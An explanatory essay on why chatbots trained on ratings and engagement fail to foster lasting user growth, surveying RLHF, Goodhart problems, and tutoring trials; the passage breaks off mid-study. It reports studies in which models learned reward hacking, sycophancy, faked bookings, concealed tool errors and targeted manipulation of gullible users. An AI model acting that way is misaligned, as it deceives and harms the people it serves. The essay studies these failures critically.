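# User Growth as a Training Target for Conversational AI

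## What user growth means and how training targets go wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text one short piece (a token) at a time. Their developers first train them to continue enormous amounts of existing text, and then train them again so that the answers suit the people who read them. For open-ended conversation, much of that second stage relies on readers judging which of two answers they like better. User growth is a different goal. It means a lasting improvement in a person's abilities, knowledge, feelings or relationships, compared with what would have happened without the chatbot. (In business, the same phrase means a rising number of customers.) For example, a pupil who gets a clear solution to a quadratic equation from a chatbot may or may not grow in this sense, depending on whether she can solve such equations by herself a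 month later.

### Training on preferences

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behavior with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model to make high-reward behavior more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often produce the reward by checking the answer. But no program can check a reply to someone who wonders whether to leave a marriage, so developers base the reward on human opinion.

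In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual training method. Developers first train a chatbot on example answers until it follows instructions. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, record which each person prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well.

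The reward model gives each answer a single number *r*. The standard formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the answers score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people choose the first about 73% of the time. It has no term for what happens to the reader afterwards.

The training signal also covers only a short stretch of conversation. According to Lambert, a training episode usually consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. In conversations with several turns, people normally judge only the last reply. Zhang's survey of reinforcement learning for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts the typical answer in the early years of this method at around 500 tokens, or a few hundred words.

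*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for an opt-in chatbot mode optimized for long-term well-being, describes someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a love interest's ambiguous signals. The chatbot keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and may well be right, but over weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of single replies don't capture that delay. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls this reliance on momentary preference "alignment myopia".

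Researchers have extended rewards somewhat beyond the next reply. *CollabLLM* (2025) bases its reward on simulated later turns of the conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) covers rewards that arrive only when a customer's issue is resolved or a purchase goes through. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found that in simulated five-turn chats, optimizing each reply by itself could make the whole conversation worse, because some harmful replies looked acceptable one at a time. But none of these rewards extends past the end of the conversation, and the third paper still scored satisfaction, using a language model.

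### Growth as a causal difference

Growth compares two states of the same person at the same later date:

growth = state after using the chatbot − state without having used it

Both states describe the person without the AI's help. For a skill, that means how well they work on their own, and for mood or friendships, it means their life outside the chat. Nobody can observe both states in one person, and the before-and-after change that many studies report is not the same as growth. Suppose a learner's test score rises 12 points over a term, while the scores of similar learners without the chatbot rise 9. The chatbot contributed about 3 of those 12 points. Studies also need to specify what "without the chatbot" means, since the alternative might be a textbook, a human tutor, a rival chatbot or nothing at all.

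A randomized trial estimates how people would have fared without the chatbot. Researchers randomly assign who gets it, so with enough people the two groups start out similar on average, even in traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot. That difference is an average, so it can hide harm to some users.

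Suppose 100 learners in a trial receive a chatbot and 40 abandon it within a week. Comparing only the remaining 60 with the control group would be misleading, because those who persisted were probably more motivated from the start. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all learners in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot. If the chatbot adds 5 points for the 60 and nothing for the 40, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. A school deciding whether to hand out the chatbot needs this figure, though a low figure may reflect low use rather than poor teaching. The analysis cannot recover the scores of learners who never sit the final test.

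Tests use different scales, so researchers often divide the gap between groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. A five-point gap on a test with an SD of 20 is an effect of 0.25 SD, enough to move a learner from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 60th percentile. In a selective class where scores have an SD of only 10, the same five points are an effect of 0.5 SD. Effects from different populations are therefore only roughly comparable.

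A developer can use a measure of user growth to study a chatbot, to choose between models, or as a training reward, and each use demands more of the measure than the last. A study requires a measure that is right on average for the current chatbot. Choosing between models requires one that ranks the candidates correctly, including the one that scores highest. When the measure is a reward, training tries many small changes in behavior and keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not the higher score reflects real growth. A questionnaire can therefore work well in a study and fail as a reward. Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups days or weeks later for evaluation first, and as training signals only where researchers have validated them.

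### Four kinds of Goodhart problem

A test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A Goodhart problem occurs when a proxy stops tracking the goal once someone optimizes it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in 1975 about statistical regularities in monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

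Selection on noise is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. The learner at the top of Friday's quiz is partly the ablest and partly the luckiest guesser. If a score equals the true value plus random error, then picking high scores also picks large errors. The correction is simple when the size of the noise is known. Take a measured gain of 10 points on a test with reliability 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in measured gains reflects real differences. If the average gain is zero, the expected true gain (for bell-shaped scores) is

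0 + 0.6 × (10 − 0) = 6 points.

For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) ranks this form as the easiest to overcome. *Goodhart Taxonomy* adds that when noise is the only problem, the top scorer is still the best choice, though its true value is probably lower than its score. That advice assumes the scores are equally noisy. A tutor with a measured gain of 8 and a reliability of 0.9 has an expected true gain of 7.2, which is higher than that of the tutor with a measured gain of 10.

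Pushing a measure to extreme values causes a different failure. Children who practice for 40 minutes a day learn more than those who practice for 10, so a developer might train a tutor to maximize practice time. The tutor then keeps a child at the screen until midnight, which is beyond the range where anyone observed that more practice goes with more learning.

How bad this gets depends on the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) again treats the measure as the goal plus error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is slight, but if they are occasionally enormous, with more extreme values than the goal itself, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if honest teaching raises a tutor's score by a few points and some odd trick raises it by fifty, most of the best scores will come from the trick.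 Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

Training can also go wrong when the target is something that accompanies growth but doesn't cause it. Curious learners ask many questions and learn a lot, but a tutor that pushes everyone to ask questions raises the count without improving learning. In Manheim and Garrabrant's two school examples, a teacher who coaches general test-taking skill weakens the link between two tests that used to agree, and one who changes the grades breaks the link between grades and learning. The same problem can affect reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

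This is worse than noise because it can favor the tutor who teaches less. Suppose Tutor A adds 4 points of real skill, while Tutor B adds 1 point of real skill and another 6 points by drilling the items on the test. Tutor B then shows a gain of 7 points to Tutor A's 4.

| | Real skill | Drilled items | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Tutor B | +1 | +6 | +7 |

Selecting by test score means choosing B, which leaves each learner 3 points of skill worse off than A would. A bigger trial would not help, because the 6 points B gains from drilling are not luck. With ten thousand learners, B would still score 7 against A's 4, and the estimate would only be more precise. A held-out measure, an outcome that training and selection never use, would help. On fresh items that B had not drilled, A would win by 4 to 1, assuming that the drilling does not carry over.

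Deliberate gaming requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a learner who wants the completion badge might paste the quiz into another chatbot. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm cobras for the money. The second party can also be the model in training, since a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to manipulate those users. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out this form of gaming because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that its results might break down once models became capable enough.

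### A case from counseling

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment. They trained a language model to write a counselor's next reply, using a reward model built from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and checked the results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health support conversations. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Meanwhile, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%.

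The decline occurred even though the preferences came from experts. It also occurred when the researchers trained on multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, and when they retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found. They got better results with a method in which another language model reads samples of the replies during training and writes penalties for suspicious patterns. That run finished at 3.80 on the benchmark, with a lower score from the reward model. MindEval is itself a proxy, and no patients took part, so the experiment shows that one proxy diverged from another but not how either relates to recovery. The 3.69 is also the best of several checkpoints, so noise probably inflated it a little.

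Lambert distinguishes this failure from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. The counseling model, by contrast, got better at producing responses that the reward model scored highly, so more preference data of the same kind might have confirmed that improvement.

### Why delayed outcomes are hard to train on

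Training could reward the later outcome directly instead of relying on quick judgments, but enough outcomes would be hard to collect and hard to attribute to the AI. The counseling run used 512 scored replies per step, or roughly 100,000 in all. By the usual conventions, a trial needs about 400 learners in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between two tutors, so a single comparison takes about 800 people and perhaps a term of waiting. Denton and colleagues note that diary studies and panels, the established ways of following people over time, scale poorly, and that AI is only one of many influences on users' lives. For example, a new teacher, a bout of flu or poor sleep can also affect a learner's score in June.

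Even if we could measure an outcome perfectly, we wouldn't know which reply deserved the reward, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. A student who spends thirty evenings with a tutor, at forty replies an evening, gets 1,200 replies before a single test score. Zhang explains that common training algorithms give every token in an episode the same credit, which is crude but workable for short answers. In a long episode, an early mistake receives the same penalty as the dozens of good moves after it. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or perceived helpfulness.

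Because the answers in the counseling run were short, the model could write 16 replies to the same prompt for the algorithm to compare. Zhang shows that if one can restore the exact situation before a step and try an alternative, the comparison gives an unbiased estimate of what that step contributed. Some software environments can be reset this way, but a fifteen-year-old can't be returned to an earlier point in a long relationship.

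Transcripts cannot fill the gap by themselves either. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and outcomes may fail to reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose half the pupils in a class are rusty, which the chat logs do not show. Their teacher knows this and switches on hints for only those pupils, and everyone passes. Perhaps the rusty pupils would have failed without hints, while the others would have passed either way. In that case, giving hints to everyone rather than no one would raise the pass rate by 50 percentage points. But perhaps the rusty pupils would have passed regardless, and hints would have made the others lazy enough to fail. Giving everyone hints would then lower the pass rate by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help. Assigning hints at random would settle the question, but a developer would need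 a new experiment for each kind of reply.

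## Training on user feedback

ChatGPT's users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives the developer free training data. The ratings also come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help rather than from paid raters. But users usually rate a reply before they have experienced its consequences, so their ratings are no better than other preference ratings at measuring long-term effects.

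### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far training on user feedback can go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits button clicks because it needs only examples labeled good or bad, not pairs of answers to the same prompt.

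In the therapy conversations, one of four kinds, users wanted to do something harmful and approved when the model encouraged them. One user, a chef who had previously overdosed on heroin, was nervous about a food critic's visit and asked about taking a small hit. The trained model called it a great idea. In the political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, and one reply praised Stalin's use of force.

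In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to announce reservations that did not exist, to carry on as if nothing had failed, or to question whether the user should book at all. In the fourth kind of conversation, the user received advice about a risky action, acted on it, and then came back. For example, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model encouraged it, and the patient returned and said they felt liberated.

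These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. When the researchers let the trained models write out private reasoning before replying, most of that reasoning justified whatever the training had rewarded. Williams and colleagues attribute these behaviors to the feedback rather than the algorithm, and a different training method gave similar results in early runs.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of bad replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people do so. It does show that such approval can affect training, even when it is rare. In a second set of therapy runs, only some users, called "gameable", rewarded harmful replies, and notes in the chatbot's memory contained hints about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

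For example, a man asked for help with his anger after shouting at his kitchen staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model suggested exploring the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it replied that his wife should be more submissive.

The model targets gameable users because doing so gets more approval than treating everyone the same. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of honest replies and the other two approve only of flattery. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, one that flatters everyone gets two, and one that can tell the users apart can get all 100. In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, the model could identify them from subtle differences in their first message or from how they responded to its first reply, though less reliably in some of these runs.

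### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy conversations barely fell. But the model's scores on public safety tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. Even without the safety examples, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreement or approval that the evidence does not justify). When only 2% of users were gameable, the test scores did not differ at all.

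The researchers then used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case.

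In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from inventing reservations, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but was a little worried about reading subtitles. The booking tool had failed, but the model didn't mention this. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first. A judge can easily mistake this for thoughtful advice. The filter removed the manipulation the judge could recognize, and the users' ratings still rewarded the rest.

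### The ChatGPT rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

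According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, not an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the click-based reward is a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

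The update passed OpenAI's pre-launch tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, adds that four employees said users were more likely to return to this version daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. This kind of A/B test could not reveal the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked.

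OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." In August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company was working on measuring "real-world usefulness over the long term." This is a better goal, since people can remain satisfied with something that does them no good. But the same post treats regular return visits as a sign of usefulness, and the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o had done well on that measure.

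OpenAI has since published more about its models' replies than about its users. When training GPT-5, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 chat model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader for these figures as for the training reward, so they may not be a held-out measure.

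OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) reported that, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, 65–80% fewer replies fell short of its standards for responding to people in distress. The company has also introduced *LifeVal*, a benchmark of how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks such as finding childcare or dealing with government paperwork. Task completion is a closer measure of usefulness than a thumbs-up, but a person can get a form completed without getting better at filling out forms.

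### Asking for the rating later

If users rate replies too early, a developer could ask them again once they know how things turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and decides which to buy, if any.
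2. Another language model, the world model, generates the outcome, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. The customer learns the outcome and only then judges which of two chatbot conversations was better.
4. Ordinary preference training uses those judgments.

In the mathematical version, both kinds of rating are averages of the same quantity, the user's utility *U*, meaning how well things go for the user:

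immediate rating = average *U* over the outcomes the user expects after the chat

hindsight rating = average *U* over the outcomes the world model predicts

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight rating only by changing what the user does. The world model may be inaccurate, but as long as it doesn't take the chat as input, the chatbot gains nothing by writing text meant to skew the model's predictions.

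In the experiments, buying nothing has a utility of 0 and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gives 0.8. If a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none, a chatbot that falsely claims the $1,000 set is 8K might leave the customer expecting a utility of 0.8, while an honest one leaves the customer with no purchase and a utility of 0. The false claim therefore gets the higher immediate rating, but the honest answer gets the higher rating in hindsight, because the set's actual utility is −1.

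Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. A larger Llama model simulated both the customer and the environment. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, which ended below zero in the shopping task. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

Two hundred people then tested two trained shopping chatbots, with half using each. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret.

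| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Users gave the two chatbots nearly identical ratings before the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. Among users of the first chatbot, the early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

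These are good results, but the setting made hindsight easy. The participants were real, but the researchers gave them their requirements, the chatbots had generated their replies in advance, and buyers learned at once whether the product met the requirements. Outcomes in life arrive in stages. For example, the transplant patient in the experiment by Williams and colleagues came back delighted after acting on the advice, because organ rejection takes longer than a day to develop. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

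Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they would never have found out if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking model learned to exploit this kind of missing information. Liang and colleagues also tested a version with full information, which closed the gap between satisfaction and utility in their simulated shop. For a real user, full information would have to include what would have happened after a different choice, which nobody can observe.

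### When the chatbot changes the person who rates it

The utility in the hindsight formula depends on the user's preferences, which Liang and colleagues treat as fixed. That is reasonable in a shop where the researchers assign the requirements, but a chatbot that someone talks to every evening for a year can change what that person wants.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's score for an AI's action depend on the person's state of mind, which the action can change. Their example is Bob, who at first does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores each one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores them at +100. If Bob scores each item as it arrives, the system loses 100 once and gains 100 each time after, so converting him yields a positive total from the third item on. If only his final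 judgment counts, the total is positive from the first item.

Carroll and colleagues say that rating in retrospect gives a system "carte blanche" to influence the people rating it. They argue that ordinary preference training is similar because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

The same thing can happen when users report their own growth. A hypothetical user, Nadia, wants to speak up more at work. Without a chatbot, she would speak in two of her next ten meetings. With a chatbot that helps her rehearse, she would speak in five. Another chatbot praises her every evening and gradually persuades her that silence is a sign of maturity. She would still speak in two meetings, but when rating her growth, she would now give herself a point for each meeting in which she kept quiet.

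| | Meetings in which she speaks | Score by her original standard | Score by the new standard | Her own score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Rehearsing chatbot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering chatbot | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

If the training target is the score Nadia gives herself at the end, the flattering chatbot wins 8 to 5. She has no false beliefs for hindsight to correct, so she could read an accurate record of all ten meetings and still give herself an 8. A randomized trial would not help either. If everyone in it were like Nadia, it would correctly show that the flattering chatbot raised self-reported growth by 6 points, although nobody spoke more often than before.

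Judging by Nadia's original standard would favor the rehearsing chatbot, but this rule can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns. It would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Nadia may also have been right to change her mind, because her meetings had too many talkers and she had learned to listen. The numbers in the table would be the same in that case. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in Bob's case look welcome.

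The paper defines influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI. By that definition, good therapy is also influence, so a chatbot meant to help people grow can't avoid it. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either allows harmful influence or forbids too much. The most cautious objective accepts an AI only if it scores at least as well as having no AI by every standard the person could come to hold. This would rule out Nadia's rehearsing chatbot, which scores 5 by the new standard, compared with 8 for having no chatbot. It would permit the flattering chatbot, which ties with having no chatbot by both standards.

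Waiting longer before asking for the rating works in some cases. Clickbait gets clicks at first but erodes trust over time, so a system trained on longer-term feedback learns to avoid it. But Bob's conversion earns more reward the longer the feedback period, because he keeps approving. Nadia's later ratings would reveal the flattery only if something, perhaps a missed promotion, made her doubt her new standard.

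GPT-4o's last users are an example of this ambiguity. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, still used GPT-4o every day. The model may have given them something valuable, or months of agreeable conversation may have changed what they wanted from a chatbot, and they would rate it highly in either case.

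Counting the meetings in which Nadia speaks would take her opinion out of the reward. It would also set speaking as the goal in advance, so she and the developer would need to agree on that goal before the chatbot had a chance to change it.

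## Learning gain and the Turkish high-school experiment

Schools already do much of what Nadia and her developer would have to do. They set goals in a curriculum before teaching starts, and they use tests to measure progress without asking pupils to judge it themselves. If any kind of user growth can serve as a training target, learning a school subject should be one of the easier cases.

### Ways to measure learning

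Researchers usually give learners one test before instruction (the pre-test) and another after it (the post-test). The difference is the raw gain. A learner who goes from 40 to 70 points out of 100 has a raw gain of 30, and one who goes from 80 to 90 has a gain of only 10, but the second learner had just 20 points left to win. The normalized gain, which the physicist Richard Hake popularized in the 1990s, divides the raw gain by the room for improvement:

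normalized gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (100 − pre-test)

Both learners then get 0.5, since 30/60 and 10/20 are the same.

A raw gain includes improvement that teaching didn't cause. Learners often do better the second time because they have seen that kind of question before, and those who had a bad day at the pre-test tend to improve whatever the tutor does. A control group corrects for both. In a large randomized trial, researchers can skip the pre-test and compare final scores, though a pre-test makes the comparison more precise.

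Normalized gain gives more weight to each point gained by learners who start near the top of the scale. A five-point improvement counts as a gain of 0.5 for a learner who starts at 90, but only 0.08 for one who starts at 40. A tutor trained to maximize its learners' average normalized gain would therefore do best by concentrating on the learners who need the least help. Learners can also inflate their gain by doing badly on the pre-test on purpose. Someone who could have scored 40 but scores 20, and later reaches 70, gets about 0.63 instead of 0.5.

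Either gain can come from cramming if the post-test follows right after the lesson. A delayed test, given days or months later, measures how much the learner has kept, but by then some learners have dropped out and others have studied the topic elsewhere. A transfer test uses unfamiliar problems that require the same idea. For example, learners who have practiced with trains and speeds might get a question about a tank filling with water. This helps detect when learners have only memorized a procedure, but a low score is hard to interpret because the learner may know the method and not see that it applies. Researchers also have no agreed scale for how unfamiliar a problem is.

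In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of chatbot tutors and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while only 34 measured any outcome for the learner or the task. There was even less evidence on transfer and delayed retention.

### Tests written for the program

Measured learning gains depend heavily on who writes the test. In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Kulik and Fletcher (2016) combined 50 controlled evaluations of older tutoring software that guides learners through each step of a problem with hints and feedback. The median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to move a learner from the 50th to the 75th percentile. But the average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used locally written tests and only 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardized tests.

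Most of the standardized test results came from large school evaluations of one mathematics program, Cognitive Tutor, so the gap between local and standardized tests could reflect the program or the size of the studies. That looks unlikely, because the gap also appears within the Cognitive Tutor studies, where the effects were 0.76 SD on local tests and 0.12 SD on standardized ones. A 1997 study of an early version used both kinds of test and found effects of 0.99 SD on local tests and 0.36 SD on standardized ones.

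Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the lessons, so reused questions don't explain the large effect on local tests. According to them, the local tests asked students to solve problems, which is what Cognitive Tutor teaches, while the multiple-choice standardized tests mostly asked them to recognize answers. Both effects may therefore be accurate, the large one for a narrow skill and the small one for a broad test that mostly covers other things.

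The 0.6 SD gap between the local and broader scores came from ordinary design by people who knew what they wanted to teach, without anyone training these programs on test scores. Training on the local score would probably widen the gap, because much of what raises that score has little effect on the broader one.

Unfortunately, a developer in a hurry will be tempted to use the narrow test because it requires far fewer learners. By the usual conventions, a trial needs only about 30 learners per group to detect an effect of 0.73 SD, but nearly 950 to detect one of 0.13 SD.

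It is less clear whether the gap carries over to chatbots. A meta-analysis of generative AI at universities, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between types of measurement tool. But a large difference can fail to reach significance when the estimate is uncertain, so I don't think this result justifies relying on a program's own test.

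### Three ways to practice math

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment conducted in the fall of 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's math curriculum.

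In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and students worked on practice problems. They then took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted toward the students' grades, and graders who did not teach the students marked the papers.

Only the practice period differed between the groups, to which the researchers assigned whole classrooms:

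- The control group had its notes and textbook.
- The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the problem and told GPT-4 to help the student solve it.
- The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. These included the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and told the model to give hints but never the full solution.

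| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

(Scores are out of 100. Those for the two chatbots are the control group's average plus the estimated effect.)

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. A simpler, preregistered comparison gave a loss of 3.5 points rather than 5.4, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' exam scores were indistinguishable from the control group's.

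When students practice with a chatbot, their scores measure the student and the chatbot together. A developer who relied on these scores would conclude that GPT Base teaches better than a textbook, when its students learned less. The developer would also conclude that GPT Tutor was very effective, although its students did no better on the exam than those who had no chatbot.

The loss seems to have come from students copying GPT Base's answers without following the reasoning, rather than from its errors misleading them. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Where it tended to use the wrong method, students did worse on the practice problem but no worse than expected on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although students should find arithmetic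 errors easier to catch. In the chat logs, the most common kinds of message to GPT Base were a pasted question and a request for the answer.

The two chatbots differed in more than one way, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of having the correct ones. It also provides little evidence about lasting knowledge, because students took the exam in the same session.

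After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better, but they had not. GPT Base users were willing to give up roughly two more minutes of exam time than the control group in return for AI help, and GPT Tutor users almost four more.

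Like the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment, these ratings were given after the event, in this case the exam, but the students had not yet seen their marks. They evidently didn't realize from taking the exam what they had failed to learn. Training a tutor on their ratings would not have penalized the harm that GPT Base did.

### Losses after minutes and after a semester

The same kind of loss can appear after a single short session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without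 warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

Former AI users solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20% of the problems, while the other group skipped 11%. Skipping is a reasonable measure of persistence here because there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

But this experiment's exclusion rule was flawed. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could solve three without knowing anything about fractions. The rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which probably left more weak solvers among the AI users.

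The second experiment fixed this by screening people with a pre-test before anyone had AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar that later disappeared. The difference in performance shrank but remained. Participants who had used AI solved 71% of problems, and the control group solved 77% (P = 0.019). They skipped 10% and 7% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.239). The fraction problems therefore provide good evidence of lower performance after AI use, but weaker evidence of lower persistence.

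In that experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The groups had similar pre-test scores, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start, so Liu and colleagues do not treat this comparison as causal. Pay did not depend on performance, and the test came moments after participants lost access to the assistant, so some of the drop may be irritation or lost momentum that would fade by the next day.

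In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a semester-long trial at the University of Maryland in fall 2025, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. They randomly gave some instructors a GPT-4o study assistant that drew on the course's materials. Instructors could set it to explain directly or to act as a tutor.

Access lowered final grades by 0.29 SD across all courses, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. Grades fell by 0.37 SD in comparisons between sections of the same course, which are fairer and which the researchers consider the clearest evidence. In those sections, participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 SD, and days active on the course site fell by 0.51 SD. The estimated grade losses were more than twice as large for students who were the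 first in their family to attend college.

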